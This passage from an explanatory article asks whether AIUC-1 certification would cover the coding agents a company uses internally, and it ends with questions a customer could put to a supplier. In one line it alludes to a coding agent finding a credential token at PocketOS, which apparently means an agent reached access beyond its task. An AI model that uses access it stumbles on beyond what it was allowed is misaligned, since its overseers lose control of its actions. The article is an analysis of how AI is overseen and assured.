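It isn't clear whether a company could get AIUC-1 certification for the agents that write its own code. The examples so far suggest the standard was designed mainly for agents as products. KPMG's certificate covers one named platform, and Schellman, the first audit firm accredited for AIUC-1, describes the standard as testing "product guardrails" for companies that build agent systems. If the invoicing company sold a chatbot that answered questions about unpaid bills, a certificate for the chatbot would not cover the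 coding agents that wrote it unless the certificate named them.

Most companies also get their coding agents from someone else. A certificate held by the agent's maker would cover the product as tested, not the credentials and settings each company adds. A test of the product alone would not have included the token the agent found at PocketOS. A customer who receives such a certificate should ask which agent it names, which version the auditor tested, and whether it covers the supplier's own coding agents.
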